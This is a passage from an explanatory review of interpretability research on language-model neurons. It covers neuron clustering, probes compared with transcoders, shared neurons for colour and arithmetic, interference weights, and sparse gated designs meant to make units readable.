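To test this, they took 50 random neurons from the layer and up to 4,096 of each neuron's strongest positive activations in a million tokens. For each token, they recorded the activations of the layer's other neurons, leaving out the eight that are active most often. They then used k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping nearby points, to sort each neuron's tokens into 16 clusters. Given an excerpt and two clusters, a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, picked the cluster the excerpt came from 93.3% of the time. In a harder version, instead of excerpts from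 each cluster, the judge saw only the strongest examples of the four other neurons most closely tied to it. The judge was still right 76.4% of the time, so a few other neurons reveal much of what a neuron is responding to.

However, k-means returns 16 clusters even for a neuron with one theme, and a judge could easily tell "red dress" from "red car". These scores show that the clusters are coherent, but not that each is a separate concept.

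A practical way to describe a single neuron is to group its examples by which other neurons are active, name each group, and state the range of activations that the names cover. Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a transcoder that splits neurons this way. Each neuron has 16 features, which can fire only when that neuron is among the most active. This transcoder leaves 22.1% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, compared with 19.5% for an ordinary transcoder with the same number of active features. Splitting neurons therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, but the judge matched this transcoder's clusters to their related neurons only 59.8% of the time, and k-means, a simpler method, did better.

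### Concepts without a neuron of their own

Researchers often look for a concept's neuron with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from a few of the model's units. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 113 yes-or-no tasks about properties such as sentiment, toxicity and programming language. For each task, they ranked the units by how much their average activation differed between positive and negative examples, then trained a logistic regression on the top few. The table shows the probes' average AUC, a measure of how well they separated positive from negative examples.

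| Model | Neurons, 1 unit | Transcoder, 1 unit | Neurons, 16 units | Transcoder, 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.921 | 0.900 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.913 | 0.882 |

Neurons outperformed transcoders in all nine model-transcoder pairings. With one unit in Gemma 3 4B, neurons did better on 70 tasks, the transcoder did better on 18, and they tied on 25.

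These scores don't show that the model has a neuron for each property. A feature that fires on half of the positive examples and never on a negative one has perfect precision, but its AUC is only 0.75 because it can't rank the examples on which it doesn't fire. A neuron whose activation only tends to be somewhat higher on positive examples can score better. Another reason for caution is that neurons in Ye and colleagues' random model came close to trained ones on a similar test.

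The tasks that transcoders consistently won involved detecting pairs of words, so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a larger test from 1,500 common pairs such as "social security" and "public health". For each pair, the test had 1,600 examples containing the pair, 800 containing only the second word, and 800 containing only the first. A neuron that detects only the word "security" would have an AUC of 0.75 on this test, because it would rank examples of "social security" above the half of the negative examples that lack "security" and tie them with the half that contain it.

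They then took the best single unit for each pair and checked whether the pair appears in the text that activates that unit most. The AUC ranges below cover the first six layers of each model.

| Units | AUC, 1 unit | AUC, 8 units | Top example contains the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder | 0.964–0.988 | 0.988–0.996 | 75.6% |
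| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder | 0.977–0.992 | 0.996–0.999 | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons in routed experts | 0.873–0.957 | 0.957–0.997 | 20.1% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski give a mean AUC of 0.988 for neurons, which matches the probes on eight neurons in Gemma 3 4B, not the single-neuron probes.

A probe can detect a word pair without a dedicated neuron by adding up partial evidence. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 after "social" and another has an activation of 1 on "security". Their sum is 2 for "social security" and 1 if only one of the words is present, so a threshold of 1.5 separates the cases even though neither neuron represents the pair.

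The negative examples also help the probe because they all contain one of the two words, so the neuron's response to other text doesn't affect the score. A neuron that responds most strongly to "homeland security" could still score well by separating "social security" from "job security", although its top example wouldn't be about social security.

A transcoder doesn't automatically have a dedicated feature either. The Qwen transcoder in the table was trained with an objective that makes short prefixes of its feature list useful on their own. A plain transcoder with a similar AUC matched only 2.6% of the pairs.

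The result is much higher for Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, than for the dense models' neurons. Each layer has 128 routed experts with 704 neurons each, or 90,112 neurons, almost nine times as many as a layer of Gemma 3 4B. With more neurons, the model may be able to dedicate one to a rarer concept. The router may also help by switching a neuron off on most unrelated text. The model's other neurons, presumably those in the expert that processes every token, matched only 0.9% of the pairs.

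If a probe for a concept succeeds but its units have unrelated top examples, that is a sign that the concept has no neuron of its own. One can then describe the concept as a combination of neurons or look for a transcoder feature, and check the top examples again. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents the word pairs that the transcoder finds, so a clean feature doesn't establish that the model itself represents the concept.

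### Functions that several neurons share

When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it relies on several neurons in layer 22. Shabalin and Piotrowski found three that also respond to other things:

| Neuron | Activation on the Russian word | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|
| 7405 | 8.00 | color words and the word "color" |
| 5039 | 5.31 | "red", "transparent" and related words |
| 10102 | 1.40 | "red", "ted" and "teddy" |

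If neuron 5039 were labeled "transparent", its role in this prompt would look like a mistake. All three neurons share the meaning "red", and adding their outputs can strengthen it relative to the meanings that only one of them has. Removing neurons confirmed that 5039 and 7405 together contribute to the prediction.

One of the researchers' own transcoders has features that fire only on "red". One such feature's decoder is roughly 0.68 times the down weight of neuron 5039 plus 0.38 times that of neuron 7405, with smaller amounts of two others. This combination has a cosine of 0.85 with the decoder, versus 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The Gemma Scope transcoder instead copied neuron 5039, including its mixture of "red" and "transparent", so a transcoder doesn't guarantee a cleaner description.

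This evidence comes from a single prompt, and Shabalin and Piotrowski call it weak. But such combinations may be common. When a Gemma Scope feature in this layer fires, the neuron closest to it is among the 128 most active neurons in 63% of cases, and at least one of the next three closest is among them in 75%. A given neuron would be among them by chance in about 1% of cases.

Addition in Llama 3.1 8B is a clearer example. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as what month is six months after August. The model appears to compute 6 + 8 = 14 and only later convert 14 to February. To test this, they copied part of the model's internal state from the prompt "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, and the answer became February. This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly. Copying in the opposite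 direction, from a months question into an addition prompt, made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. The same neurons add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The neurons fall into groups that each track the sum with a different period (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100). A period of 2 distinguishes odd sums from even ones, and a period of 10 identifies the last digit. The model represents each period T with cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), where n is the sum.

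No single neuron in such a scheme identifies the sum. A neuron with period 10 might respond to 4, 14 and 24 alike, and its top examples could include weekdays and times of day as well as sums. Plotting its activation against the numbers being added would show the pattern, but a list of top examples might not.

The formula for a gated neuron suggests one reason for dividing the work. For numbers a and b, let α = 2πa/T and β = 2πb/T. Then

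$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

A gated neuron can compute a product such as cos α cos β by reading cos α with its gate weight and cos β with its up weight. This product equals ½cos(α + β) + ½cos(α − β), so it depends as much on α − β as on α + β. Subtracting sin α sin β removes the α − β term and leaves cos(α + β).

The gate is also nearly shut whenever cos α is negative. Adding a second neuron with the gate and down weights negated corrects this exactly, because σ(g) − σ(−g) = g. Four neurons can therefore compute the cosine of a sum, and four more can compute the sine. This construction is possible but has not been observed in Llama. It would take more than 40 neurons to cover all six periods, so Llama's 28 must use a method that needs fewer neurons or is less exact.

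Removing the neurons together confirms that they matter. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated this test and also removed 87 of a transcoder's 131,072 features, choosing those that write most strongly to the part of the stream where the model stores the sum.

| Removed from layer 18 | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| nothing | 94.3% |
| the 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| all 87 features | 30.6% |
| only the 63 features that closely match neurons | 75.2% |
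| only the other 24 features | no noticeable change |

The table suggests that the 24 less closely matched features affect accuracy, although Shabalin and Piotrowski describe them as artifacts of incomplete transcoder training. If the 24 did nothing, accuracy should have stayed near 75% when all 87 features were removed. They may act as a backup for the other features, or removing the other 63 may leave many answers barely correct, so that a small further change makes them wrong. Either way, the effect of removing one unit, or even one group, can greatly understate its importance.

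The 28 neurons came from studying a known behavior. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looked for groups without choosing a behavior first, using only the weights of GPT-2 and other ungated models. The method scores how closely the directions one component writes match the directions a later component reads. For two neurons, the score is the absolute value of the cosine between the earlier neuron's writing vector and the later neuron's reading vector.

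Wang's main test of a group used attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. One group contained all five known induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Removing the whole group reduced the model's in-context copying by 94.7%. This shows that weights can reveal a functional group, but it doesn't test groups of neurons, gated or not.

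Applying the method to neurons requires caution because it compares so many pairs. GPT-2 small has about 620 million pairs of neurons in different layers. If their vectors were random, the largest cosine among these pairs would be about 0.2, even though a cosine that large would be very unlikely for a single pair chosen in advance. In a gated model, each reader has two reading vectors, so the method would have to score the gate and up weights separately or use the effective encoders.

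### Connections that do little in practice

As Wang notes, weights show which channels a model can use, not which ones it uses on actual text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured how large this difference can be. It studied "virtual weights", which give the direct effect of one unit on another through the residual stream. The simplest is the dot product of the vector one unit writes and the vector another reads. An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

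Such weights result from superposition. The model in this study has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a stream of 256 dimensions. If the token vectors pointed in random directions, a typical token would have a cosine of about 0.2 with at least one unrelated token. Training is unlikely to remove such an overlap unless the overlap makes predictions worse.

For example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". But the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can only make predictions worse, though its effect is tiny because other parts of the model reliably override it.

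To find such weights, Turner and colleagues measured each weight's "effectiveness", which estimates how much the model's predictions change without it:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here a lists the amounts the weight adds to the tokens' scores, and p is the model's probability for each token. If a weight changes the score of only one token, the variance is p(1 − p)a². Adding 5 to the score of a token with a probability of one in a million gives an effectiveness of about 0.00001, while adding 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 gives 0.08, so the smaller change is thousands of times more effective. For "utions", the effectiveness was roughly a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

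They also measured "helpfulness", the increase in the model's loss when they removed a weight. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so size alone was a poor guide to helpfulness. But the most effective weights were nearly all helpful. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

The remaining 15% are still about 50 million weights, roughly 17 times the original model's parameter count. So identifying interference isn't enough to make even this tiny model easy to read.

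Large weights are sometimes helpful rather than misleading. For example, one feature that detects Chinese text has its largest weights on Chinese punctuation and the first bytes of Chinese characters.

The model has only one layer and ordinary ReLU neurons, and the researchers measured weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores, not between neurons. So their results don't show how common interference is in a large gated model. But vocabulary projection has the same weakness, because the token list for a down weight consists of virtual weights from the neuron to the output scores. Some tokens on the list may never be plausible when the neuron is active.

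A similar correction could help here. On text where the neuron is active, one could multiply the activation by each token's projection score, square the result, and weight it by p(1 − p), where p is the token's predicted probability. Tokens that still rank high are those whose probabilities the neuron changes. For a connection between two neurons, one can at least check whether both are ever strongly active in the same passage.

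### Designs meant to make single units readable

Another response to these failures is to train models whose units are easier to interpret, for example by forcing most of the weights to be zero. According to Turner and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights made a model more interpretable but less capable, although larger models reduced this trade-off. Turner and colleagues also cite a replication by Drori in which the small, readable circuits from such models were sometimes unfaithful to what the model computed.

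Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, keeps only a few neurons active instead. A gating network scores a very large set of neurons and selects the top eight in each of several parallel channels. With s_i for the score of neuron i, each channel outputs

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }8} s_i\,(w_{\text{in},i}\cdot x)\,w_{\text{out},i}.$$

The score multiplies a linear reading of the input, much as the gate's output does in SwiGLU, but without a SiLU or GELU. If the scores are also linear in the input, as in the earlier designs this selection method comes from, each selected neuron is bilinear, so its effective encoders would describe it at any strength. One neuron's weights would still not be enough to tell when it is selected, because selection depends on the scores of all the others.

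This design seems to improve performance for a given amount of computation. Schug trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on four budgets and compared the layer with ordinary, SwiGLU and two kinds of mixture-of-experts layers. It had competitive or better perplexity throughout. Putting a nonlinear function back into the neurons made a 1.2-billion-parameter model worse:

| Function applied to each neuron | Perplexity on test text |
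|---|---|
| none | 18.19 |
| Swish | 20.64 |
| GELU | 20.84 |
| ReLU | 21.09 |

However, the design can take longer to train than dense layers that use the same amount of computation, because current hardware runs dense layers more efficiently. The design also needs many more parameters. In the largest models, each token uses fewer than 0.1% of the feed-forward parameters, but the rest still take up memory.

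The evidence for interpretability comes from a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Schug compared the sets of neurons the model selects for different tokens. The set for "dog" resembled those for other animals, and the set for "Max" resembled those for other names. In prompts such as "The turtle was", replacing the selected neurons and their scores with those for another noun shifted the prediction moderately towards that noun's usual adjective.

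These results concern combinations of neurons, so they don't show that a single neuron in this design has one meaning. Sort tests on individual neurons, using excerpts from their full range of activations, would compare the design with SwiGLU more directly.
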